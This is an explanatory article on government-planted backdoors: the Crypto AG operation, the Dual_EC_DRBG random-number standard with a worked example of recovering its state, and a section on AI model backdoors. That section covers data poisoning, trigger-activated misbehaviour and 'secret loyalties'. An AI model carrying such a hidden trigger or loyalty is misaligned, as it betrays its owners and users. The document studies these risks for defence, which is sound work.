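# State-implanted backdoors in technology and what they imply for AI models

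## What is a state-implanted backdoor, and how do we know about the cases?

A backdoor is a hidden way into a technical system, or a hidden behaviour of it, that someone put there on purpose. It is state-implanted if a government agency, or a company or engineer working for one, put it there. The agencies involved mostly do signals intelligence, which means they intercept and decrypt other people's communications. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Over the past several decades, intelligence agencies have secretly weakened cipher machines, a public standard for generating random numbers, and equipment on its way to customers.

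AI models can also contain backdoors. Researchers openly publish methods for building backdoored models, because defences are hard to test without them. It is difficult to say whether those papers also help agencies that have long planted backdoors in secret, and any answer has to start with what the agencies did before.

### Backdoors and ordinary flaws

Published definitions differ on whether a backdoor must be intentional. The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, whether or not anyone intended it. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission's definition, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, requires an "intentionally designed vulnerability". The stricter definition is more useful here because, without intent, any programming mistake that gave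 access to a system would count as a backdoor.

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, divide a backdoor into four parts. If a manufacturer builds a maintenance password into every home router it sells, the login page is the input source, the password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal check is the payload, and the administrator rights the intruder gains are the privileged state. The backdoor needs all four to work. They also compare the router as it really is with what the maker and the owner each know about it. A backdoor is in the device and known to the maker, but the owner doesn't know about it. An accidental flaw is also in the device, but neither of them knows about it.

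Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, defines the term similarly, using three tests. The mechanism must subvert the maker's disclosed purpose, run without the owner's consent, and be controlled by someone the owner was never told about. If criminals break into a legitimate software-update service, the service is compromised, but by these tests it is not a backdoor.

Whether a backdoor must be secret is more debatable. The digital-rights group EFF argues that a backdoor can be public, and points to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption scheme of the 1990s that was openly designed to give the government access. That is a fair use of the word, but the cases that bear on AI models are the covert ones, where the agency needed the victim not to know about the backdoor.

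### Keys and random numbers

Most of the historical cases concern encryption, but only a few basics are needed to follow them. A cipher is a procedure for turning a readable message into gibberish and back again. The key is a secret number used in the procedure, so encrypting the same message with different keys produces different gibberish. Designers of modern ciphers assume that the enemy knows the procedure, so they rely on the key alone to keep messages secret.

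A key of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all but adds very little work for the user. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) gives this imbalance as the reason attackers look for ways around the mathematics. Trying every key does work when keys are short. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and by 1996 researchers had broken web encryption of that strength within 30 hours on standard hardware.

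Computers create encryption keys using a random-number generator. This is usually a program that takes a small, unpredictable starting value and computes from it a long run of numbers that look random but aren't. Anyone who knows the starting value, or can work out the program's internal state from some of its output, can compute the same numbers and therefore the same keys. That person can then read the encrypted traffic without breaking the cipher.

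In 2006 a developer of Debian, a free operating system, disabled two lines in its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the unpredictability used to generate keys. Until May 2008, affected machines could generate only 32,767 different key pairs, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance and look up the right one. The source code was public the whole time. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to suspect sabotage, but they add that a saboteur could have made the same edit and passed it off as an honest mistake.

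### Flaws that agencies find and keep

An agency that noticed the Debian error in 2007 would have had to choose between telling the developers and keeping quiet so it could use the error. Agencies regularly face the same choice with zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about.

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the formal procedure by which the United States decides whether to disclose or withhold a flaw. The agency that learns of the flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object, and a board drawn from across the government then decides. If the board withholds the flaw, it reviews that decision every year. Britain has a similar process. The NCSC, the cyber-defence arm of GCHQ, acknowledged in 2018 that it and GCHQ do not disclose every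 flaw they find and sometimes judge that "retaining" one serves national security better.

In the American charter, the government writes that it "has not created these vulnerabilities". A backdoor differs from a flaw kept secret because planting it creates a new danger instead of leaving people exposed to an existing one. It is unclear whether the American board ever reviews planted weaknesses, because the charter exempts certain categories of vulnerability from review and the list is classified.

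### Nobody but us

An agency that keeps a flaw or plants one hopes that the other side will not be able to use it. American officials call this idea NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* describes it as an answer to a problem earlier codebreakers mostly did not have. In the Second World War the Germans and the Americans used different cipher machines, so breaking the German one did not weaken the American one. Now governments use the same operating systems and encryption, and a hole that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry may also let a foreign service into the Pentagon. A NOBUS weakness is supposed to avoid this problem because only one party can exploit it.

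There are two quite different grounds for believing that. One is scarcity. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director whom Buchanan quotes, gave the example of a flaw that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit: if nobody else has the acres, he saw no legal or ethical duty to get it fixed. The other is a secret key. Export versions of the office program Lotus Notes in the 1990s used 64-bit keys, but the program scrambled 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could recover them and attached the result to each message. The NSA therefore had 2⁴⁰ possibilities left to try and everyone else had 2⁶⁴, about 17 million times as many. (Lotus described the arrangement in its technical documentation, so it was hardly covert, though many customers may have missed it.)

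A backdoor protected by the scarcity of computing power and mathematicians becomes less secure as rivals acquire both. A secret key is much harder for outsiders to break, but anyone who steals it gains full access at once. Agencies do lose secrets. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published its charter amid concern over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had then used in large attacks.

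Exclusive access also tends to make a backdoor harder to deny. Schneier and colleagues scored five weaknesses, some deliberate and some apparently accidental, on ten properties that a saboteur would care about. Lotus Notes and Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number generator behind the best-known backdoor in a public standard, scored high on control, meaning the saboteur's power to decide who can exploit the weakness. Both scored low on deniability, and both required many people to know about the plan. Debian's error and two other bugs, Heartbleed in OpenSSL and a stray duplicated line in Apple's code, scored high on deniability but low on control, because anyone who found them could exploit them.

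The evidence for this pattern is limited to five cases, the scores are judgement calls, and the three bugs that looked innocent probably were. Still, the reason behind the pattern seems sound. A backdoor that only one party can use needs a key, and a party caught holding that key cannot plausibly claim the backdoor was an accident.

### Three routes in

An agency can get a backdoor into someone else's equipment in three main ways, all of which can be explained by analogy with ordinary door locks.

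A state can implant a backdoor by controlling the company that makes a product and having it build in secret access. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, did this with Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

A state can shape a technical standard so that products built to it contain a backdoor to which the state secretly holds the key. Companies that follow the standard install the backdoor themselves and may never know it. Dual_EC_DRBG reached products this way.

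An agency can also tamper with computer equipment on its way to the buyer. This practice is called interdiction, and what the agency adds is called an implant. It is like someone at a sorting office opening a parcel, swapping the new padlock for one he has a key to, and resealing the box. The customer gets a bad lock even though the maker is honest and the standard is sound.

*Cybersecurity from Within* (Polevod, Shelest and Tkach) gives a similar list: influence over standards and certification, management of supply chains, and covert changes to hardware and software. It groups all of these under kleptography, which originally meant the study of cryptographic systems built to leak secrets only to the attacker who designed them. The wider sense includes the committees, shipping and paperwork that these operations also depend on.

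The routes suit different purposes. Schneier and colleagues expect weakening a standard to require much persuasion and many participants, but to affect many users and be hard to undo. It also exposes everyone who adopts the standard, including the agency's own citizens. Weakening a product involves fewer people but reaches fewer victims, who may switch to a competitor. Altering one customer's copy is the most precise option, but the agency has to repeat the work for every target.

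### The same problem in AI models

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers (billions in the bigger models) that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the text or images in its training data. Programmers do not write the model's rules, as they do for most other software. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that an attacker who slips bad examples into the training data (data poisoning) therefore changes what the model does without leaving any line of code for an inspector to find.

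A basic AI backdoor works much like the router's maintenance password. The model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or circumstance, and then does something its owner does not want, such as writing insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish this from a secret loyalty, where an attacker trains the model to serve the attacker's interests across many situations with no particular trigger. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users then have all of the model's weights, but it is hard to work out from billions of numbers what the model will do.

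Much of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from published experiments. Banerjee and Aarne cite one by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Defenders need to know that a poisoned share of the data too small to notice can still matter, but attackers can read the published result too.

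A publication matters to an attacker for its uplift, which is what the attacker can do with it that it couldn't do without it. Uplift depends on the reader. A large signals intelligence agency may learn nothing from a paper that saves a lone hacker a year of work, or it may save a month if its cryptographers have no head start in that field. To estimate the uplift for a state, we therefore have to estimate what the state could already do, and the main evidence for that is the historical record.

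### What the record rests on

The record has four main sources, and they are good for different things.

Leaks have revealed more about recent operations than any other source. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's internal documents. Much of Buchanan's account depends on leaked files like these, including his figure of more than $250 million a year for the NSA's encryption-breaking programme. Snowden's leak also included budget papers that, according to a press account excerpted in Slashdot's *US Mounted 231 Offensive Cyber-Operations in 2011, Runs Worldwide Botnet*, put the number of machines given covert implants each year in the tens of thousands. Such documents are detailed about budgets and goals but can be vague about how any one backdoor worked, and careful writers still differ over how much they prove. Buchanan states as fact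 that the NSA put the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, while Schneier and colleagues, writing two years after the leaks, still used the word "allegedly".

Declassified documents cover older events, and the agencies chose what to leave out. The NSA released a history of its Cold War work that the historian Matthew Aid, quoted by Slashdot, praised for its candour about both successes and "abject failures", but a fourth volume stayed classified. The U.S. government (2015) released an earlier version of its vulnerabilities procedure with passages removed, and in places little is left except the codes for the legal exemptions that justify the cuts.

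Forensic analysis means taking a device or program apart, which requires no government's cooperation. It can establish that a backdoor exists, and comparing successive versions of the software sometimes shows when it was added. It is much less useful for establishing who added it and why. Thomas and Francillon exclude some questions of intent from their framework as social or political matters that technical analysis cannot settle.

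Official inquiries can fill that gap when they have the legal power to demand files and question witnesses, but they are rare. The Crypto AG case is unusually well documented because Swiss official reports and journalism both cover it.

All four have the same defect, because only operations that came to light can be studied, and those are not a fair sample. After the Snowden leaks, the security company Thinkst asked in *If the NSA has been hacking everything, how has nobody seen them coming?* why defenders had not caught any of the NSA's operations on their own. If they missed those operations, they have presumably missed others. Thomas and Francillon observe that documented backdoors are generally simple, often just a fixed password, and that complex samples are scarce. Perhaps most backdoors are simple, but it could equally be that people mostly find the simple ones.

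The record therefore probably understates what agencies can do, but it may also understate how often they fail. If a target never bought the doctored machine, or a routine update wiped out an implant before anyone used it, nobody outside the agency would have had reason to write about it. Guesses about undisclosed capabilities can also be too high. In 2016 the researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA was holding dozens of undisclosed software flaws, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). He had previously assumed hundreds, and he had only "moderate confidence" in the new figure. Those flaws were found rather than planted, but for backdoors too, a lack of evidence is a poor reason to assume that an agency's abilities are unlimited.

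The record also leans heavily towards the United States because American documents leaked. No public leak from the Russian or Chinese services has matched the scale of the Snowden collection, so a shorter list of known Russian or Chinese backdoors is weak evidence that those services have planted fewer.

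## How did the CIA and the BND read messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines?

The CIA and the BND could read the messages because they secretly owned Crypto AG, the Swiss company that made the machines. From 1970 they controlled its designs, so they could sell secure machines to some governments and weak ones to others. They still had to intercept the messages and decrypt them by computer, which was feasible only because the machines were weak. The agencies called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon, and called the company Minerva, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

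Much of the detail comes from a 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers, both of which were leaked to reporters, according to the National Security Archive. The best check on the CIA history is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee had no doubt that the history was authentic, but it found the passages about Switzerland often imprecise and some details demonstrably wrong.

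### Hagelin and Friedman

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swede, became known for a cipher machine that the US Army adopted in the Second World War. American factories built about 140,000 of the machines. Hagelin became a close friend of William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker of his generation, who later worked for the NSA. Hagelin moved to Switzerland after the war, and his company followed in 1952. Governments that distrusted both superpowers liked buying from a neutral country.

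In 1951 the two men met at the Cosmos Club in Washington. The meeting was reportedly the basis of a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States some control over Hagelin's machines (National Security Archive, 2020). In the following years Hagelin told the NSA and GCHQ how his machines worked and which countries were buying them. He also agreed not to sell his most advanced model to certain governments.

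Friedman's *Report of Visit to Crypto A.G. (Hagelin)* (1955), originally Top Secret, describes his trip to the company that February. The NSA released it in 2014 among more than 7,600 documents from Friedman's career, over 400 of which concern Hagelin or his company. According to the Crypto Museum, the agency blacked out large parts of most of those, so before 2020 outsiders could tell there had been an arrangement but not exactly what it was.

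### Weakening a machine through its manual

Hagelin's main products in the 1950s were two mechanical machines, the C-52 and the more advanced CX-52. Each had six wheels ringed with small pins, which the operator set to active or inactive before starting. For every letter of the message, the machine read one pin on each wheel, and the pattern of active pins determined how far to shift that letter along the alphabet. The wheels then turned, bringing new pins into position, and the next letter got a different shift. The recipient set up an identical machine in the same way, which produced the same shifts and undid them.

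Such a machine has a weak point: its wheels eventually return to their starting positions, and the shifts then repeat. If every wheel moves one place per letter and the six wheels have 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions, this takes 29 × 31 × 37 × 41 × 43 × 47 letters, or about 2.8 billion, because the numbers have no common factors. A careless choice of wheels shortens the cycle. For example, wheels with 26 and 38 positions return to their starting positions after 494 letters instead of 988, because both numbers are divisible by two.

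Repetition matters because a codebreaker who has two messages enciphered with the same run of shifts can subtract one from the other. The shifts cancel out, leaving the difference between two pieces of ordinary language. The codebreaker can then guess a likely word in one message and check whether it produces sensible text in the other.

The wheels on the CX-52 stepped irregularly, because the pins also influenced which wheels moved. This made the machine harder to break if the user set it up well. But the length of the cycle now depended on the settings instead of being a simple product of the wheel sizes, and poor settings could make the cycle short.

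That let the NSA weaken the machine without changing its hardware, so a customer who took one apart would have found nothing wrong. The agency wrote the operating manuals for some CX-52s on the company's behalf and steered users away from the most secure settings.

### Buying the company

The understanding with Hagelin depended on his goodwill, and he was ageing. In 1967 the French and West German intelligence services approached him about buying the company, and he told the CIA. The Americans did not want the French as partners. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for $5.75 million, taking half each, and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein.

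Owning the company gave the agencies more control than the understanding had. They could now choose its managers, approve its designs and decide what each customer received. A state that controlled an AI developer could similarly decide how the developer trained its models. The two agencies also shared the company's profits.

The agencies bought Crypto AG as the industry was replacing mechanical wheels with electronics. In an electronic machine the encryption procedure is in the circuits, so the designer can build in a weakness that remains even if the customer follows the manual carefully. The Washington Post reported that, according to the CIA history, the NSA designed the procedures for the electronic machines. According to other accounts, Germany's central cipher office, the ZfCh, apparently supplied weakened algorithms too.

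### How an electronic machine can look stronger than it is

An electronic machine could have a long key and still be weak if a codebreaker had to search only part of that key. The key lengths in this example are illustrative and don't come from any particular Crypto AG model. A computer that tries a billion keys a second needs about 585 years to try every 64-bit key. If a hidden flaw means that only 40 bits need searching, the same computer finishes in about 18 minutes. The customer still enters a 64-bit key and has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

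By the late 1970s most cipher machines produced their shifts with electronic shift registers, each of which holds a row of bits. At each tick every bit moves along one place, the last one is output, and the circuit fills the empty place with a new bit calculated from some of the others. The key sets the starting bits. A single register is easy to break, so designers combine the outputs of several.

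Codebreakers commonly used correlation attacks against these machines, as Jacobs explains in *Maximator* (2020). For example, a machine might have three registers of 20 bits each and output whichever bit at least two of them agree on. Trying every combination of starting bits would take 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about a billion billion. But each register matches the output three-quarters of the time. A codebreaker can therefore test the million or so starting positions of one register and look for the one that matches about 75 percent of the time, since the wrong ones match only about half the time. Doing this for all three registers takes about three million attempts.

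The attack needs a fairly long stretch of output produced with one key, because a wrong guess can match a short stretch well by luck. The cryptographer Thomas Siegenthaler published this kind of attack in the mid-1980s, and others published faster versions in the late 1980s. Before Siegenthaler's work appeared, a customer relying on published research would have found it hard to recognise that kind of weakness.

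### Different machines for different customers

The GPDel calls the two kinds of machine "weak" and "strong". A codebreaker could break the encryption of the weak ones with realistic effort. Crypto AG exported both kinds, but as far as the committee could establish, the company never sold a weak one to the Swiss authorities.

The CIA and the BND often disagreed about which countries should get weakened machines. The Americans wanted to read nearly everyone's messages, while the Germans objected to spying on allies. One such dispute was over Turkey, a NATO member. Turkish diplomats had been using one-time pads, which are unbreakable if the key material is never reused, but they ran the same key tapes repeatedly, which made their messages readable. When Turkey asked Crypto AG for new machines, the two agencies could not agree on whether to protect it from spying, as the Germans wanted. The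 Americans then went to the Dutch communications-security authority, which had the electronics company Philips make a weakened version of a different machine for Turkey. Jacobs reports that even the Dutch codebreakers did not know about this for several years.

### What the agencies got out of it

According to the leaked documents, Crypto AG supplied more than 120 governments, its machines at times accounted for at least 40 percent of the machine-enciphered messages the NSA decrypted, and they produced about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reporting. Jacobs puts the company's share of the market outside the communist countries at 70 to 80 percent.

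The percentages are the agencies' own assessments, and nobody outside the agencies has been able to check them. The 40 percent is a share of what the NSA decrypted, which may differ a lot from the share of what it wanted to read. The Soviet Union and China, two of its most important targets, did not buy from Crypto AG. The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) points out that they developed their own encryption. The company's customers were mostly countries that had not. However, in 1988 Warsaw Pact intelligence services tried to obtain the company's machines through third parties, possibly to study them, but the GPDel does not give their reasons.

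Jacobs thinks people who were not closely involved in the codebreaking wrote most of the internal histories and credited Crypto AG with some successes it had nothing to do with. An Iranian hit team murdered Shapour Bakhtiar, Iran's last prime minister under the Shah, in Paris in 1991. A BND document attributes the intercepted Iranian messages about the killing to Crypto AG machines. A Dutch source told Jacobs that the Iranians had enciphered them by hand, and that Dutch codebreakers and apparently several others had broken them. A similar dispute concerns the 1986 bombing of the La Belle discotheque in West Berlin, after which President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages. Jacobs's Dutch sources never saw Crypto AG traffic coming out of Libya, but they had not intercepted the messages Reagan cited and could not rule out that Crypto AG machines had encrypted them. These sources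 are anonymous and may have their own reasons for giving this version, but their accounts make the official tally look less reliable.

South American military dictatorships used Crypto AG machines in Operation Condor, their joint campaign against political opponents in the 1970s, without knowing that the CIA owned the company. The National Security Archive's *The CIA's 'Minerva' Secret* (2020) therefore asks how much American officials knew about atrocities in Argentina and the assassination of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier.

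### The other countries that were reading along

Countries besides the United States and West Germany could also read messages from the weak machines. In 1976 Denmark started a signals intelligence partnership with Sweden and West Germany. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. In 1979 the members named it Maximator, after a Bavarian beer. Jacobs revealed its existence in 2020, drawing on several documents and three independent sources in Dutch intelligence.

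The partners shared intercepted messages and details of the algorithms in the machines their targets used. The BND explained how Crypto AG's weakened algorithms worked but did not reveal who owned the company. Each country then had to work out for itself how to exploit the weaknesses, partly so that no partner could pass invented decryptions to the others.

Belgium was not part of Maximator, because its members thought Belgium had too little expertise in signals intelligence. Belgium bought weakened Crypto AG machines, and both Maximator and the older alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could read its messages.

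The partnership mattered most in the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's navy and diplomats used two Crypto AG models, the HC550 and HC570. The Dutch could already read their messages before the war, but Britain's GCHQ could not because it had neglected Argentina. According to a Dutch source directly involved, a specialist from the Netherlands travelled to GCHQ and explained how the machines worked, and the British worked out the rest themselves. In one BND document, the writer instead assumed that the British had got the method from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ may have asked both and that the Dutch answered first.

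During the war the Argentines discovered that someone was reading their messages. They could not replace the machines quickly, so they started changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. This made codebreaking much harder, because an hour's traffic might not contain enough text for an attack to work. Even so, the BND history claims that the operation strongly influenced the outcome of the war and may have decided it, though intelligence agencies tend to make such claims about their own work.

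The Dutch company Philips also sold a weakened machine, the T1000CA, nicknamed Beroflex, with an algorithm that Dutch codebreakers had helped design. To break it, the codebreakers had to find the right one among 2²⁴ (about 17 million) sets of equations, each with 150 equations and about 110 unknowns. With more equations than unknowns, a wrong set almost always contradicts itself, so a computer can discard it. General-purpose computers of the time were too slow, so Philips designed a special chip. The finished device needed 150 steps for each set and performed a million steps a second, so the whole search took about 42 minutes. The Dutch sold the device to the United States and the Maximator partners. The CIA history describes the NSA and the German cipher office as "forced to procure" it.

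The partnership shows the risk, for NOBUS, of relying on a weakness that depends on an algorithm staying secret. Anyone with the algorithm and enough skill could exploit the machines without a secret key, so when the BND deliberately gave the algorithms to four other countries, it had no key to withhold from them.

### Engineers who noticed

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it, but some of the engineers who did not know still worked out that something was wrong. The Washington Post reported that in 1977 the chief executive dismissed an engineer after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. The engineer had apparently repaired the Syrians' machines without asking headquarters.

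That same year the company's former head of research and development used contacts from his military service to reach the Swiss federal police. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it deliberately weaken machines for export. He was right, but the police could not prove it. In 1979 the army's signals office recommended getting a suspect machine from abroad and examining it. Arranging this took until 1982, and by then the head of the federal police had decided not to open a criminal investigation for the time being. A year later the specialists concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. They had found that the machine's circuits did not match its user documentation, which was suspicious but could have been an ordinary mistake.

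The investigators had an insider's accusation, a rough idea of what to look for and a machine to examine, but they still could not determine whether Crypto AG's machines had a backdoor. This is perhaps the most useful part of the Swiss record for judging how well a backdoor can be hidden.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and accused him of spying. He knew nothing about the weakened machines. Iran held him for nine months, and he returned to Switzerland in January 1993 after bail of about $1 million was paid, reportedly by the BND. The company dismissed him that spring and tried to make him repay the bail. He then began talking to journalists, and former employees told them about rigged machines.

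The federal police investigated again in 1994. They interviewed Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the others had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but no further. In their final report of May 1995, they admitted that they had not identified the real owners. They later sent Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising the inconclusive result. The company cited the investigation as proof that the accusations were unfounded.

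The CIA called Bühler's arrest and its aftermath the most serious security breach in the programme's history. The breach also helped persuade the German government to leave the programme. Bernd Schmidbauer, who oversaw the intelligence services for Chancellor Helmut Kohl, later said that the political risk had grown after the arrest and that the end of the Cold War had changed Germany's view of the threats it faced. The BND withdrew at the end of 1993 and sold its share for $17 million. The Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994.

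### What Swiss intelligence knew

The police could not find out who owned Crypto AG, but Switzerland's foreign intelligence service already knew. It had obtained reliable information about the company since the autumn of 1993. According to the GPDel, the service told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind Crypto AG. It wanted to break the weak machines' encryption itself, and it valued its relations with the Americans more than a criminal case.

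At first the Swiss service gathered technical details of the algorithms on its own. From around 2002 it could do so reliably only because the Americans agreed. The GPDel concluded that the two services were cooperating, and that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what the company did. The committee thought the Americans had obviously seen an advantage too, since a Swiss service that benefited from the operation had a reason to help protect it.

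The arrangement was legal because Swiss law allows the country's intelligence service and a foreign one to jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. The committee objected mainly that only a few officials knew, and that no defence minister before Viola Amherd, who held the post during the inquiry, found out. In 2017 the head of the intelligence service refused to accept a written note on the subject. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news service, reported that government ministers learned of the affair only in the autumn of 2019.

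The CIA remained the owner until 2018, when Crypto AG closed and two new companies took over its business, one for Swiss customers and one for the rest of the world. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published the story together, with technical advice from the Crypto Museum. The Swiss parliamentary inquiry began two days later. Only the leak of the agencies' own histories, half a century after the purchase, established what the company's former head of development had told the police in 1977.

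Switzerland's own machines were secure partly because its specialists could inspect them and influence their design. But the GPDel also found that another Swiss manufacturer, which it did not name, had sold insecure encryption equipment to the federal government, including the intelligence services.

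## How did the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG work, and how did it reach products?

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, which the NSA supplied. Whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking one to the other. An eavesdropper with that number and about 30 bytes of output can compute everything the generator will produce next, including encryption keys.

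Dual_EC_DRBG was public from the start, unlike the algorithms in the weak Crypto AG machines, but knowing the algorithm doesn't help an eavesdropper who lacks the secret number.

### Arithmetic on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means they divide each result by the prime and keep only the remainder. Modulo 17, the point (5, 1) is on this curve, because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1.

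Two points on the curve can be added to get a third. Draw a straight line through them, find the other place where it meets the curve, and flip the sign of y there. To add a point to itself, use the tangent. If Q = (5, 1), adding it to itself repeatedly gives these multiples:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

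From 10Q onwards, the x values repeat in reverse order with the sign of y flipped, so 15Q is (3, 16), the mirror image of 4Q. The nineteenth multiple is a special point that acts as zero, and then the cycle starts again.

A computer can find even enormous multiples of Q quickly by repeated doubling. Finding the multiplier from Q and the resulting multiple is much harder, and is called the discrete logarithm problem. On this tiny curve you can try all the possibilities by hand. The smallest curve in the NIST standard, P-256, has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best published methods would need roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

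### How the generator runs

The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. Each round has two calculations, where x( ) means "take the x-coordinate":

- output = x(*s*Q), with the top 16 of its 256 bits dropped
- next state = x(*s*P)

Each round therefore produces 240 bits, or 30 bytes. An outsider who sees them cannot recover *s* without solving a discrete logarithm, so the design looks safe.

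The weakness is in the relationship between P and Q. The curve has a prime number of points, so every point except zero is a multiple of every other, and P = *e*Q for some number *e*. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, explained in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* what someone who knew *e* could do with it. Since *s*P = *s*(*e*Q) = *e*(*s*Q), an attacker can multiply the point behind the output, *s*Q, by *e* to get the point behind the next state, *s*P, without finding *s*.

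### Recovering the state

This example uses the small curve with *e* = 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6), and omits the step that drops bits. Suppose a device is in state 5. It computes 5Q = (9, 16) and outputs 9. It then computes 5P = 15Q = (3, 16), so its next state is 3.

The attacker sees only the 9. Putting x = 9 into the curve's equation gives 749, which leaves a remainder of 1, so y is either 1 or 16. Either value works, because three times (9, 16) is (3, 16) and three times (9, 1) is (3, 1), and both give the next state as 3. The attacker then computes 3Q = (10, 6) and correctly predicts that the next output will be 10. The same steps predict the 0 after that, and every later output until the device receives new random input.

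In the real generator, the attacker also has to guess the 16 missing bits. There are 65,536 possibilities, and about half can be discarded because no point on the curve has the resulting x-coordinate. Each of the remaining 32,000 or so gives a candidate for the next state and a prediction of the next output. The attacker compares these predictions with what the device sends next. Shumow and Ferguson tried this with a Q they had made themselves, and 32 bytes of output identified the state every time. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues later cut the whole search to 3.7 seconds on one processor core (*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, 2014).

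The computation needed for the attack grows very quickly as the attacker sees less of a block. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the attack becomes impractical if the attacker sees fewer than about 26 of the 32 bytes of an x-coordinate.

Whoever picks the points can easily get *e*. P is the standard starting point for its curve, so a designer who wanted a backdoor would choose Q. In the small example, the designer could multiply P by 13 to get Q = (5, 1). The matching *e* is 3, because 3 × 13 = 39, which is one more than twice 19. A computer can do the same calculation for a 256-bit curve in a fraction of a second. Anyone who starts with only P and Q has to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find *e*, which makes the backdoor a good example of NOBUS protected by a secret key.

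A designer can also choose Q in a way that rules this out. The usual method is to publish an arbitrary string, scramble it with a hash function (a standard one-way procedure), and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer cannot steer it towards a point with a known *e*. NIST's other standards already included such a method.

### Drafting the standard

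The generator came out of a project to write a random-number standard for American banks. X9, a committee under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), started the project around 1998 but had made little progress by the time NIST's John Kelsey joined in 2003. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalls that the project became mainly a US government effort, run by NIST and the NSA with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. NIST then wrote its own version of the standard, Special Publication 800-90, with largely the same authors and text.

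The NSA's role was hard to see from outside. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found no document published at the time that named the agency as the generator's source. Several NSA employees took part in a NIST workshop in July 2004, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented the generator there. He justified its slowness by saying that it offered "increased assurance", because its security was supposed to rest on a single well-studied mathematical problem.

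NIST was in a poor position to check that claim. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked whether someone, perhaps "one of the NSA guys", could look over the section. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) listed this reliance on NSA expertise among the things that had gone wrong, along with an editing committee that paid little attention to outsiders.

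Dual_EC_DRBG was included in an international standard before it was included in NIST's. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished draft on random numbers that did not include the generator. Of the 24 voting countries, 19 approved the draft. The United States objected to the entire document and submitted a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI draft, with the same P and Q that NIST later used. ISO adopted a standard containing Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005.

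### Questions about Q

In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could have been generated in a way that avoided this, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The private key Johnson described is the number an attacker would need. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

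By January 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian cryptography company Certicom, had found the backdoor and filed a provisional patent application. They proposed using it to give law enforcement access to keys, and also described ways to prevent it, including hashing a string to get Q. They noted that secure web connections begin by exchanging unencrypted random values, where an eavesdropper could find the output needed for the attack.

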